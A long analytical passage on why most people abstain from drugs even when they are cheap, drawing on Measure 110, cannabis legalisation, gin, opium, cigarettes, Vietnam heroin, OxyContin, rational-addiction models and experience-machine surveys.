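Oregon's Measure 110, a short-lived law passed by ballot, took effect in February 2021. It set a $100 fine for possessing a small amount of any drug, and people could avoid the fine by calling a health line. Overdose deaths then rose steeply. Noah Spencer estimated in 2023 that the measure had caused 182 additional deaths in its first year, but Spruha Joshi and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared Oregon with a different combination of states. In 2024, Michael Zoorob and colleagues no longer found a link between the measure and deaths once they adjusted for when fentanyl had reached each state's drug supply. Fentanyl had spread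 through Oregon's supply at about the time the law changed.

Oregon legislators restored criminal penalties from September 2024, after complaints about public drug use and long delays in funding treatment. Overdose deaths are a poor measure of how many people use drugs, since a more dangerous supply can kill more people even if nobody new starts. Oregon therefore provides little evidence on whether the law had been keeping abstainers from using drugs.

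### Legal cannabis

Legal sale changes much more than decriminalisation does. Customers can buy a labelled product from a licensed shop, often for less than they paid a dealer. They also seem to value legality itself. In Amlung and MacKillop's study, demand became elastic at about $16 a gram for legal cannabis, compared with $14 for illegal cannabis.

Pacula and Lundberg (2014), in *Why changes in price matter when thinking about marijuana policy*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that a 10% price cut produces 3–5% more new users under 18 and about 2.5% more regular users. They also stress that harm depends mainly on how much regular and heavy users consume, which counts of users do not measure.

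In 2023, Stephanie Zellers and colleagues compared pairs of adult twins in which one lived in a state with legal recreational cannabis and the other did not. The twins in legal states used cannabis about 20% more often. Growing up in different families can't explain that gap, but twins who like cannabis may be more likely to move to a state where it is legal, such as Colorado.

Much of the long-term growth in American cannabis use has come from people using it more often. Jonathan Caulkins calculated in 2024 that the proportion of Americans who used it daily or almost daily rose fifteenfold between 1992 and 2022. The proportion who used it at all grew far less. That period began long before any state allowed recreational sales, so changes in the law can't have caused all of the increase.

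Evidence from 2025 extends this to people and places with little earlier exposure to legal cannabis. Benjamin Han and colleagues reported that past-month use among Americans aged 65 or older rose from 4.8% in 2021 to 7.0% in 2023. This may still fit the values reading. Most people that age have long had settled lives, which should keep them away from a drug that threatens what they care about, but an occasional cannabis gummy may threaten very little. Some were probably also returning to a drug they had enjoyed in the 1970s. Germany legalised possession and home growing in April 2024, but not sales in ordinary shops. The first official evaluation, in September 2025, found no sudden surge in use, which had already been rising among adults for years.

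In the American household survey for 2025, about 85% of people aged 12 or older had not used marijuana in the past month, even though roughly half of Americans lived in states where adults could legally do so. Inexperience can't explain all of this abstinence. Close to half of Americans have tried marijuana, so perhaps a third of those who were not using it already knew what it was like. The survey does not record their reasons, but some may have found it unpleasant or not worth the money, and others may have enjoyed it but disliked how it affected their work or their evenings with their children.

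## Populations in which an intoxicant became cheap and abundant

A few times, an intoxicant has gone from scarce to cheap and plentiful within a generation or less, a much bigger change than most taxes produce. It happened with gin in eighteenth-century England, opium in nineteenth-century China, cigarettes in the twentieth century, heroin among American soldiers in Vietnam, and prescription opioids in the United States. These episodes come closer than any price study to showing what abstainers do when a drug suddenly becomes easy to get.

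### Gin in England

In 1690, Parliament opened distilling to almost anyone, partly to replace French brandy while England was at war with France. Grain was cheap, and about 1,500 stills opened in London. According to History Today's *End of the Gin Craze*, they produced more than six million gallons of raw spirits a year by 1735, and in poorer districts one house in every four or five sold gin. Sellers supposedly promised to make customers drunk for a penny, when a London labourer earned about 24 pence a day.

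Gin also reached people who had not drunk much before. *Sex differences in the neural mechanisms mediating addiction* notes that men had drunk most of England's ale, beer and wine. But women sold gin to other women where they gathered.

The amount of gin produced sets a rough upper limit on how many people drank heavily, since nobody counted the drinkers. History Hit's *What Was the Gin Craze?* puts production in 1751 at seven million gallons, enough to give about 400,000 people a fifth of a litre every day. The country had nearly four million adults, so at most about one in ten could have drunk that much, and fewer if many others drank a little. Illegal gin would raise the limit, and the share of heavy drinkers was probably higher in London.

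Parliament tried repeatedly to stop the craze. The strictest law, in 1736, set the licence fee so high that only two sellers ever paid it, and the rest sold illegally. *Can legislation prevent debauchery?* (Warner, Her and colleagues, 2001), a statistical analysis of wages, taxes and spirits consumption from 1700 to 1771, reports that consumption rose again soon after each new law, even the 1751 act, which usually gets the credit for ending the craze. Production did fall to 4.25 million gallons in 1752, but the University of Victoria's account of the period also mentions poor harvests, more expensive food, lower wages and Methodist preaching. When the harvest failed in 1757, Parliament banned distilling from grain for about three years.

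The same analysis suggests that consumption declined only after many people had experienced gin's worst effects. If so, drinkers may have needed to learn how gin harmed them before they cut down, as the costs reading would predict. But they also learned how it harmed their children, so the values reading can explain the decline too.

### Opium in late imperial China

In 1820, opium was still a luxury in China. The historian Stephen Platt calculates that the nearly 5,000 chests arriving from India each year could supply about 40,000 average habitual smokers, or 100,000 of the lightest daily smokers (reproduced in Far Outliers, *Opium Culture in Qing China*, 2022). Even 100,000 smokers would have been only a few hundredths of one per cent of the population.

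Imports then grew enormously, and by the end of the century Chinese farmers were growing far more opium than India sent, at a lower price. Figures collected for an international commission in Shanghai in 1909 put the harvest of 1906 at about 35,000 tonnes. A chest held roughly 60 kilograms, so this was equal to some 580,000 chests. Platt's figures imply that one chest supplied 8 average smokers or 20 light ones for a year. At those rates, the harvest could have supplied

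580,000 × 8 ≈ 4.6 million average smokers, or 580,000 × 20 ≈ 11.6 million light ones

That is about 1–3% of a population of more than 400 million. The historian Jonathan Spence, writing in 1975, thought about 10% of the population smoked around 1890 and 3–5% smoked heavily. There could have been that many heavy smokers only if each smoked much less than Platt's average smoker. Any estimate of the number of addicts depends on a guess about how much an addict smoked.

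Historians also disagree about what smoking opium did to people. Newman's *Opium Smoking in Late Imperial China* (1995) challenges the idea that the drug ruined the nation. Newman accepts that some smokers became addicted and ended up in a pitiable state, but he thinks historians need to explain why, with opium cheap and easy to find, "so many people smoked lightly or not at all". Frank Dikötter, Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun developed this view in *Narcotic Culture*. The book's introduction cites Newman's finding that opium rarely damaged the health or shortened the lives of most smokers. According to Horus T’an's review, the book blames much of the later misery on the campaigns against opium, which made smokers outcasts and pushed them towards morphine and heroin.

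Witnesses at the time contradicted each other. The essay in Pinyin.info's *Opium Smoking* describes a sober and industrious people, with far less ruinous vice than drink caused among educated men in the writer's own country. Missionaries described towns with more opium shops than rice shops, and smokers who had lost their businesses. But missionaries probably saw the worst cases, because smokers came to them for a cure.

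Newman and Dikötter are probably right that opium did not ruin most smokers, but good health is weak evidence that a smoker was not dependent. Many patients at Swiss heroin clinics hold jobs while taking doses that would kill someone without tolerance. A merchant who smoked opium every evening for thirty years might never have found out whether he could stop.

In a century of rebellion and famine, opium was also one of the few medicines that worked against pain and diarrhoea, so some people must have started smoking it because they were ill. The imperial government began a serious campaign against opium in 1906, and Britain agreed to phase out exports from India. Cultivation fell steeply, then recovered under the warlords. Smoking largely disappeared only in the early 1950s, when the new Communist government closed the trade with mass campaigns, compulsory treatment and executions.

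### Machine-made cigarettes

A skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day. By the mid-1880s, a machine patented by the American inventor James Bonsack could make about 120,000. American consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963, or about 12 a day, counting non-smokers. Armies gave soldiers cigarettes with their rations in both world wars, and manufacturers advertised heavily.

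Tobacco came closer to universal use than any of the other drugs. In Britain in 1948, 82% of men smoked tobacco in some form and 65% smoked cigarettes. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965.

Few of these smokers were weighing a known risk of cancer against the pleasure of smoking, because the link to lung cancer became widely known only after 1950 and the disease usually takes decades to appear. The first cigarette often makes people cough or feel sick, so many must have continued for reasons other than pleasure, such as wanting to look grown up. Smoking fell very slowly once people knew about the harm. About one in ten American adults still smoked in 2024, sixty years after the Surgeon General's report publicised the evidence.

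Higher taxes, smoking bans and disapproval also made smoking less attractive during those decades, so information alone did not cause the fall. But doctors, who saw the harm most directly, quit far faster than other people. David Nelson and colleagues reported in 1994 that smoking had fallen from 18.8% in the mid-1970s to 3.3% around 1990 among American physicians, but only from 31.7% to 18.3% among registered nurses.

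The costs reading explains this history well. The pleasure of a cigarette hardly changed between 1950 and 2024, but people learned how harmful smoking was, and most stopped or never started. In the early years, people's values gave them little reason to refuse cigarettes because smoking did not seem to threaten anything they cared about. Most smokers also started in their teens, when they had few of the commitments that a long addiction might damage. Turner's argument for keeping cocaine away from children applies fairly well to teenage smokers.

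Smoking also shows how hard it can be to act on a change of mind. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, and most of those who try in a given year fail. Smoking now goes against their values and any reasonable assessment of its harms, but after tens of thousands of rewarded puffs they keep smoking.

### Heroin in Vietnam

Around 1970, dealers in South Vietnam began selling American soldiers heroin that was more than 90% pure. It was so cheap that soldiers could smoke it in cigarettes instead of injecting it, even though smoking wastes much of the drug. In 1971, the US government started testing soldiers' urine before they flew home. It also commissioned Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to find out what happened to them after they returned. Her team interviewed about 900 men between 8 and 12 months after their return.

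*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2016) gives the main results:

| | In Vietnam | First year at home |
|---|---|---|
| Used heroin | 34% | 10% |
| Dependent on heroin | 20% | 1% |

Robins later wrote that about 85% of the men had been offered heroin in Vietnam. If so, about six in ten of those offered this cheap, potent drug never used it, which is the most direct measure of refusal among the episodes here. The other four in ten did use it, compared with about one in 500 Americans who now use heroin in a given year.

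About 59% of the soldiers who used heroin (20 of every 34) had symptoms of dependence, more than twice the 23% that Anthony and colleagues found among heroin users in the general population. If only unusually vulnerable people try heroin at home, the rate should have been lower in Vietnam, where a third of the men tried it. Part of the gap may come from how Robins defined dependence, but heroin was also purer and cheaper in Vietnam, and soldiers had a year to keep using it. They used it mostly behind the lines or on leave, which suggests that boredom mattered at least as much as fear of combat.

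Robins's team interviewed 617 men in late 1974, three years after their return. Only 12% of those who had been addicted in Vietnam had relapsed at any time since returning, according to the follow-up report quoted in Bet On It's *What the infamous heroin study said*. Almost half had used heroin again at least once, so about three in four of those who used it again did not become readdicted. *Vietnam veterans three years after Vietnam* reports that men who used heroin in the United States were no more likely to use it regularly than marijuana users were to use marijuana regularly.

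According to Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, a soldier could pass the urine test by staying off heroin for three days, so the list of men who failed would have missed some who were addicted. Robins used that list to find extra drug users to interview, but she also drew a random sample of all returning men and asked them about heroin. Her results could therefore include men who had passed the test.

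The veterans knew what heroin felt like, so inexperience can't explain why they stopped. Most said they could easily get it at home, but the heroin there was weaker and more expensive, and people usually injected it. Their families would have been horrified, and the police might have arrested them. Flying home exposed the men to these deterrents and, at the same time, brought them back to the people and plans they cared about, so either could explain their recovery.

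The veterans' low relapse rate also fits ordinary learning from reward. The mice in Geneva pressed their lever eagerly after a month away, but they were back in the same box. A veteran in Ohio was thousands of miles from the barracks, friends and routines that had come before each dose. If those surroundings had triggered much of his desire for heroin, he would have felt less of it at home. The addicted anesthesiology residents often went back to the same operating rooms and the same drugs. An estimated 43% of them would relapse within 30 years, but that period is ten times as long as the one for the veterans, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

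### OxyContin and the triplicate states

In January 1996, the American company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. A user who crushed the tablet could get the whole dose at once. Purdue marketed OxyContin to family doctors for long-term pain and falsely claimed that it carried little risk of abuse. Revenue from the drug rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. Insurance paid much of the bill for most patients.

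Prescription opioids became so common in the United States that 38% of adults took them in 2015, according to Beth Han and colleagues. That year, 4.7% of adults misused them and 0.8% had a prescription opioid use disorder.

Overdose deaths rose steeply after 1996, but it is hard to tell whether OxyContin was responsible, because it was launched nationwide and much else changed in those years. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gets around this problem using documents from lawsuits against Purdue. When the drug came out, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special three-copy forms, with one copy for the doctor, one for the pharmacy and one for a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing.

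Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In Purdue's focus groups, doctors in the triplicate states showed little interest in OxyContin, and the company's researchers advised it to market the drug elsewhere. In the years after the launch, the other states received more than twice as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states.

Alpert and colleagues then compared how deaths changed in the two groups of states:

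effect = (change in the other states) − (change in the triplicate states)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced every state equally, such as new national guidelines on treating pain. It gives the right answer only if deaths would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Deaths in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1996, which supports that assumption.

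From 1996 to 2000, states that did not require triplicate prescription forms had 5.46 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people. By comparing them with states that did, Alpert and colleagues attribute 1.29 of these deaths to greater exposure to OxyContin. Without that exposure there would have been 4.17, so it raised deaths by about 31%. In 2011–2017 the increase was 76%. They estimate that from 1996 to 2017 the states without triplicate forms would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths if they had required the forms when OxyContin launched.

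The difference seems to come from OxyContin and the way Purdue sold it, rather than from the forms making doctors permanently more cautious about all opioids. Michigan and Indiana had dropped their own triplicate forms in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. Lasting caution should have protected patients there too, but overdose deaths rose almost exactly as in states that had never had such forms. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that mostly did not require the forms, were also nearly identical in states with and without them.

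The group has only five states, four of them among the largest in the country, but Alpert and colleagues found similar results when they compared only large states or only urban counties. When they picked other sets of five states at random, they never got an effect as large. Their estimate that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996 is much less certain, because it extrapolates from differences between states to a country with no OxyContin.

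### From tablets to heroin and fentanyl

In 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. Deaths involving heroin then rose faster in the states where people had misused the old tablets most. From about 2014, when dealers began mixing fentanyl into heroin, deaths from fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids also rose faster in those states.

Many of the people who switched would presumably have refused heroin in 1995. Pradip Muhuri and colleagues reported in 2013 that about 80% of Americans who had recently started using heroin had misused prescription painkillers first. However, only 3.6% of people who started misusing painkillers went on to heroin within five years. The few who did switch had learned to want opioids, as Byrnes's account predicts, and heroin had become the cheapest way to get them.

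Fentanyl spread more because supply changed than because people began to want it. Dealers liked it because it was cheap to make and easy to smuggle, and many users didn't know they were taking it. Production moved to Mexico after China restricted its manufacture, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023, then fell by about 40% to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026.

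Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell even faster, from 74,091 in 2023 (El Colombiano, *Muertes por sobredosis de fentanilo cayeron 34 % en Estados Unidos*, citing official data) to 38,084 in 2025 (Newser, *Overdose Deaths Dropped 14% Last Year*). Opioids of all kinds still killed an estimated 44,564 Americans in 2025 (CDC, *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). The improvement is also uneven, as overdose deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026 (Jennings, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, 2026).

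Opioid use may have fallen much less than deaths did. HealthDay's *CDC Launches New Channel To Track US Overdose Deaths And Provide Resources* (2026) reports that deaths fell 12.3% in the year to March 2026, while suspected overdoses fell only 2.6% as a share of emergency visits. People may be surviving overdoses that would have killed them in 2022, either because the drug supply is weaker or because of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Researchers still disagree about why deaths fell. WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) describes experts who credit naloxone, wider access to treatment and a deal with China on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, while the White House credits border security.

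Dependence is harder to count than deaths. SAMHSA's household survey estimates that 4.0 million people had an opioid use disorder in 2025, about 1.4% of Americans aged 12 or older. Surveys like this one miss many of those affected. Katherine Keyes and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the true number in 2019 was 6.7 to 7.6 million, which would be between 2% and 3%.

### Despair and supply

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton explained the American epidemic differently. They grouped overdoses with suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease as "deaths of despair", and argued that worsening work, family and community life had increased all three among less educated Americans. If despair is the main cause, people turn to drugs because their lives have got worse, and a cheap supply only determines which drug they take.

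Alpert and colleagues tested this with the same comparison between states. If despair had been growing faster outside the triplicate states, suicides and alcohol deaths should have followed the same pattern as overdoses. Both were already rising faster there before OxyContin's launch in 1996, but unlike overdoses, neither changed course afterward. Adjusting for unemployment and other economic shocks changed the results little.

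This is strong evidence that supply explains when and where overdoses increased. It doesn't explain why some patients became addicted and others with the same prescription did not, and hardship may well be part of the reason. Circumstances can also affect when overdoses increase. Dasgupta cites an estimate that the pandemic and its restrictions could account for up to 49% of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020, although lockdowns also left more people using drugs alone, with nobody there to call for help.

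Londoners seem to have drunk more gin when they could afford more of it, so despair explains the gin craze less well than its reputation suggests. Hogarth's *Gin Lane* shows gin amid squalor, and many drinkers were certainly poor, but the craze grew while food was getting cheaper and incomes were rising. Consumption fell as bread became more expensive and wages dropped.

Soldiers in Vietnam had both misery and abundant heroin, and they left both behind when they went home, so their case can't separate the effects of the two. Smoking spread among rich and poor alike, in boom years and in the Depression, so despair explains little of its rise. But in recent decades, poorer and less educated people have been much slower to quit. Hardship seems to affect who stays addicted more than how an epidemic begins.

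### How many people each drug captured

The figures for the five episodes are only roughly comparable. The tobacco figures, from the survey by Anthony and colleagues, cover people's whole lives up to the interview, while the painkiller figures cover a single year.

| Drug and population | Used it | Dependent or heavy users | Dependent or heavy users per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gin, English adults, 1751 | unknown | at most about 10% | unknown |
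| Opium, China, about 1890 (Spence) | 10% | 3–5% | 30–50 |
| Tobacco, Americans aged 15–54, early 1990s | 76% | 24% | 32 |
| Heroin, US soldiers in Vietnam | 34% | 20% | 59 |
| Prescription opioids, US adults, 2015 | 38% | 0.8% | 2 |

Dependence can be rare in a population because few people try the drug or because few of its users become dependent. More than a third of American adults took painkillers, but most took tablets for a short time and for pain, and only about 2 in 100 had a disorder. In Vietnam, a majority of the soldiers who used heroin became dependent, so most soldiers avoided dependence by never trying it.

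Many people have reasons to refuse a drug even when it is cheap. Some soldiers must have worried about being useless in a fight, and others about what their parents would think. Many Chinese smokers smoked only when they shared a pipe with guests. People also differ in how much they enjoy a drug, and some who try tobacco or opioids only feel sick.

The shares are this large partly because people often lacked the usual reasons for refusing or learned them too late. Smokers started young and didn't know that smoking caused cancer, patients trusted their doctors, and soldiers were far from the lives at home that drug use would have put at risk. When a drug looked harmless, even people whose values would otherwise have led them to refuse it had no reason to.

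The 20% figure for soldiers is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the values reading, in which most ordinary people would refuse even a cheap and reliable source of reward. These men were not looking for heroin when the army sent them to Vietnam, and few had been addicted to anything like it before. But about six in ten of the men who had the chance to use heroin never did, even though a planner who cared only about pleasure would have had fewer reasons than usual to refuse. Robins's figures don't show how many of those who refused would have accepted if they had been sure they could stop when they went home.

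## Why values and costs are hard to separate

Soldiers in Vietnam could buy heroin cheaply, but they still risked failing a urine test, taking a bad dose or going home addicted. Their choices therefore don't show what people would do if a drug had no bad consequences.

### Two towns with identical statistics

Let w be the highest cost that a person would accept to use a drug. It equals the pleasure they expect, minus the strength of any objection they would still have if the drug had no drawbacks. The person uses the drug if w is greater than the cost they face. Someone who would refuse the drug even if it were free and harmless has a w below zero.

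Imagine two towns of 100 people where using the drug costs 50 points. In each town, ten people have a w of 60, so they use it. The other 90 have a w of −20 in the first town and 20 in the second.

| Cost of using the drug | Users in the first town | Users in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |

In both towns 90% abstain, and cutting the cost by 40% doesn't change that. But if the drug were free and harmless, 90% of the first town would still refuse it, while everyone in the second would accept it. We can't tell the towns apart using data collected at a cost of 30 or more, because we learn only that an abstainer's w is below the lowest cost they have faced. Most abstainers have a w below zero on the values reading, and between zero and the cost they face now on the costs reading.

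Real people would vary more, so drug use would rise gradually as costs fell. Researchers would still have to guess where it would level off.

Evidence from settings where drug use has few costs can at least limit our estimate of how many people would refuse a drug that had none. Anyone who uses a drug despite its costs would presumably also use it without them. About four in ten of the soldiers who were offered heroin took it, so at most about six in ten would have refused it if it had no costs. The low rates of addiction among health workers don't tell us much about this, because those workers have so much to lose.

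But the limit of six in ten applies only to those soldiers in that place. They might have had a much lower w at home, among people they cared about.

### How values and costs depend on each other

A cost deters only someone who values what it damages. Suppose that using a drug brings a 10% chance of losing a job. The expected loss is 20 points for someone who values the job at 200, and 2 points for someone who values it at 20. We can't say how much of the first person's 20 points comes from the risk and how much from caring about the job, because the 20 is the probability of losing the job multiplied by its value. If either were zero, the job would give them no reason to refuse the drug.

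Valuing a job for its own sake is still different from valuing it for the pleasure it brings, but the difference shows up only in cases like the rabbit and the amnesia pill, where the person choosing would never feel the loss.

Stigma and law make values and costs even harder to separate, because they are largely other people's values, which the potential user experiences as costs. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 find a drug repugnant and would refuse it on any terms, and that each of them adds one point to the disgrace of using it. Another 60 have no objection and would accept a cost of up to 20 points, and the other ten would accept up to 50. If disgrace is the only cost, it totals 30 points, which is more than the 60 would accept, so 90 people abstain.

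Only 30 of those 90 abstain because of their own values. But if 11 of the objectors changed their minds, the disgrace would fall to 19, and all 60 of the people with no objection would start using the drug. The costs reading is right about each of the 60, yet the town abstains because some people there have strong values. To imagine the same town without stigma, we have to imagine the objectors with different values. Legislators pass laws against drugs partly because voters think drugs ruin lives, so those laws raise the same difficulty.

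Drug use can also change how much a person values the drug, perhaps after even one dose. Suppose that a woman who has never taken an opioid says she would refuse a free and harmless one. After three weeks on opioid painkillers for a broken leg, she says she would accept. Some economists assume that people have settled tastes and discover them by trying things. If so, her second answer is better informed. On Steven Byrnes's account, the painkillers created her taste for opioids. Both explanations predict the same answers, so her answers alone can't show which is right. Her first answer is a better guide to whether she would start using a drug that became cheap, and her second is a better guide to whether she would continue.

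### Rational addiction

Some economists have tried to explain addiction without separating values from costs at all. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that people have stable preferences and plan ahead to get as much satisfaction, or utility, as they can over their lives. Past use affects them through a stock, S, that the model calls consumption capital. In the basic version, the stock changes at the rate

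c − δS

where c is how much the person is using now and δ is how fast the effects of past use wear off. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes the person worse off but can also make another dose more attractive. Before each dose, the person considers its full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm to their wellbeing and earnings.

A drug is potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads them to use more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

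(σ + 2δ) × A > B

Here σ is the person's impatience, A is how strongly past use increases the benefit of another dose, and B is how steeply the harm from each extra unit of stock rises as the stock grows. Suppose A is 2, B is 3 and δ is 0.5. For a patient person with a σ of 0.1, the left side is 2.2, so the drug isn't addictive. For an impatient person with a σ of 0.8, it is 3.6, so the same drug is addictive.

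Strong addictions have a tipping point. If someone's stock of past use is below it, their use falls to zero, and if it is above, their use keeps growing, perhaps until it levels off much higher. The population therefore divides into abstainers and heavy users, with few people in between. Becker and Murphy give cigarettes and cocaine as examples. A stressful period, such as a posting to Vietnam, can push one person past the tipping point while another with the same preferences never reaches it. So 90% of people could abstain even if abstainers and users had identical preferences.

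Much of this resembles Byrnes's account of how a dose changes what someone wants, but in the economists' model the person's preferences never change. Those preferences always included a rule for how much a dose is worth after a given amount of past use. The model also counts pleasure, health and everything else the person cares about as utility, so although it may correctly predict who will abstain, it can't show whether an abstainer was protecting future pleasure or something they valued more than pleasure.

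The model's most distinctive prediction is that people will cut down now if they expect a drug to become more expensive. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that earlier evidence for this was fragile. They tested the prediction using cigarette taxes that American states had passed, and found that consumption fell before the taxes took effect. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found, though, that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

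But smokers who plan ahead may still be unhappy with their plans. Gruber and Koszegi built a second version of the model in which preferences are inconsistent over time. A smoker might want to quit next month, then prefer to put it off when next month comes. This version also predicts that people will smoke less before an announced tax rise, so the tax data can't show which version is right. The difference matters for policy because if smokers are harming themselves in ways they would like to prevent, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than it would be otherwise.

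Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, notes that under the original theory, addiction is a kind of rational behaviour and needs no more government attention than any other consumer choice. In an earlier article, *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, he calls such theories unfalsifiable and "based on wildly inaccurate assumptions". The philosopher Jon Elster objects that many addicts are ambivalent and wish they had more self-control.

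Becker and Murphy answer the last objection by comparing smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term costs. We should then expect failed attempts to quit while people look for a method that suits them.

Treating people as planners with consistent preferences works fairly well for a smoker who tries chewing gum and then a clinic, but badly for a woman with an electrode in her thalamus who begged her family to limit her access to it. A planner with consistent preferences has no reason to give up an option, because they can leave it unused.

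### Imaginary machines and pills

Philosophers have tried to set aside the drawbacks of pleasure by imagining a source of it that has none. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether you would spend your life floating in a tank, with electrodes in your brain giving you experiences you had chosen in advance. Once inside, you would believe they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have since treated this refusal as proof that people care about more than how their lives feel.

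Most people refuse Nozick's version. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) found that only 16% of 79 people would connect. But acceptance depends heavily on how researchers describe the choice. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really millionaires in Monaco.

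Weijers also asked people to advise a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in or out of the machine. In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews these studies.

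| Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 16% |
| Enter a machine, in a shorter description (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| Take an experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |
| Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Stay rather than be a millionaire in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Stay rather than be in prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
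| Boris should choose a much more enjoyable machine life (Weijers) | 55% |
| Boris should choose an equally enjoyable machine life (Rowland) | 10% |

De Brigard argues that people prefer to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that they may also be avoiding risk. This would explain why about half his students said they would stay in the machine, although each group was small. If people refuse heroin for the same reason, they may not particularly object to reward and may just prefer not to risk a life that suits them.

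Many people also don't believe that the machine has no drawbacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused in Weijers's test of the original story disregarded one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Since 84% of participants refused, this group made up about 29% of everyone he asked. If all of them would have accepted a machine they trusted, acceptance would have been about 45% instead of 16%. People who can't believe in a perfect machine would probably find a harmless version of heroin just as hard to believe in.

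Others refused because they had responsibilities to other people, or because a girlfriend would be sad. Philosophers usually treat such answers as mistakes, because Nozick's question is only about what is good for the person who enters. But they are some of the most useful answers here because, on the values reading, people refuse drugs for the same kind of reason.

The pill resembles a drug more closely than the machine does. Somewhat like cocaine, it changes how good life feels but leaves the person awake among their real friends. Since 53% accepted the pill and 47% refused it, it's hard to believe that nearly everyone would make the same choice about a harmless drug. But a hypothetical pill doesn't put anyone's marriage at risk, so people might answer differently if it were real.

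Rowland asked 81 people whether someone named Boris should choose a real life or one that wasn't real but would feel equally good. Boris would never know which life he had, yet 73 people said he should choose reality. This is the best evidence that people value something besides pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection and checked their written explanations. Only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself.

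However, even someone who valued reality only slightly would choose it if they lost no pleasure by doing so. We therefore can't use the 90% figure to estimate how much pleasure people would give up to stay in touch with the real world. In Weijers's version, where the machine offers far more pleasure, a slight majority recommended using it. Rowland's explanation is that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight.

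People may also apply different standards to themselves and to others. Löhr (2018) notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who would refuse the machine would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. They may be biased towards their current lives, or attached to particular people the stranger has never met.

In a discussion of one of Byrnes's essays on AI, a commenter suggested that a mathematician would refuse a drug that made them feel as if they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Byrnes agreed, but thought the answer would depend on what the drug did. He guessed that the mathematician would accept a drug that led to a real discovery on another important problem and real admiration for it, but would refuse one that gave them a false memory of a proof. He thought they would also refuse a drug that produced only the good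 feeling, because it would sound to them like cocaine.

Byrnes's explanation is that people have innate drives to satisfy their curiosity and be admired, and the mathematician has learned to want the events that satisfy those drives. A good feeling alone is not one of those events. But a mathematician who thinks of cocaine also thinks of addiction, so the comparison brings back the drug's usual drawbacks. Byrnes also expected that some people would accept a secret solution and take credit for it, so not everyone would insist on earning the admiration.

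### People who pay to weaken their own cravings

Surveys about imaginary pills have no consequences for the people who answer them, but some people spend real money or effort to make a pleasure weaker or harder to get.

Naltrexone blocks opioids and also makes drinking less rewarding for many people. In a 2023 review of trials, Melissa McPheeters and colleagues estimated that it prevented a return to heavy drinking in one of every 11 people who took it. The psychologist John David Sinclair argued that patients should take it before they drink, so that they learn alcohol is no longer very rewarding.

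The update rule from the pizza example shows why the timing might matter. Suppose a man values drinking at 8, naltrexone reduces its reward to 2, and his learning rate is 0.5. His valuation falls to 5 after one drinking session, 3.5 after two and 2.75 after three. If he takes the tablets but never drinks, his valuation stays at 8, and he may want alcohol as much as ever when he stops taking them.

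People addicted to opioids have been less willing to take naltrexone. In a trial that Joshua Lee and colleagues published in 2018, 28% of those assigned to monthly naltrexone injections never started them, compared with 6% of those assigned to buprenorphine, which partly replaces the drug they were using. Patients have to go through withdrawal before starting naltrexone, and many may have been avoiding the withdrawal rather than the loss of the reward.

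More than half a million people have signed up to GAMSTOP, a British scheme that blocks them from licensed gambling websites for a period they choose and can't cut short. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published an American experiment in 2022 in which participants could set daily limits on their own phone apps. Participants gave up an average of about $4 to have access to the limits for three weeks, and the limits reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%.

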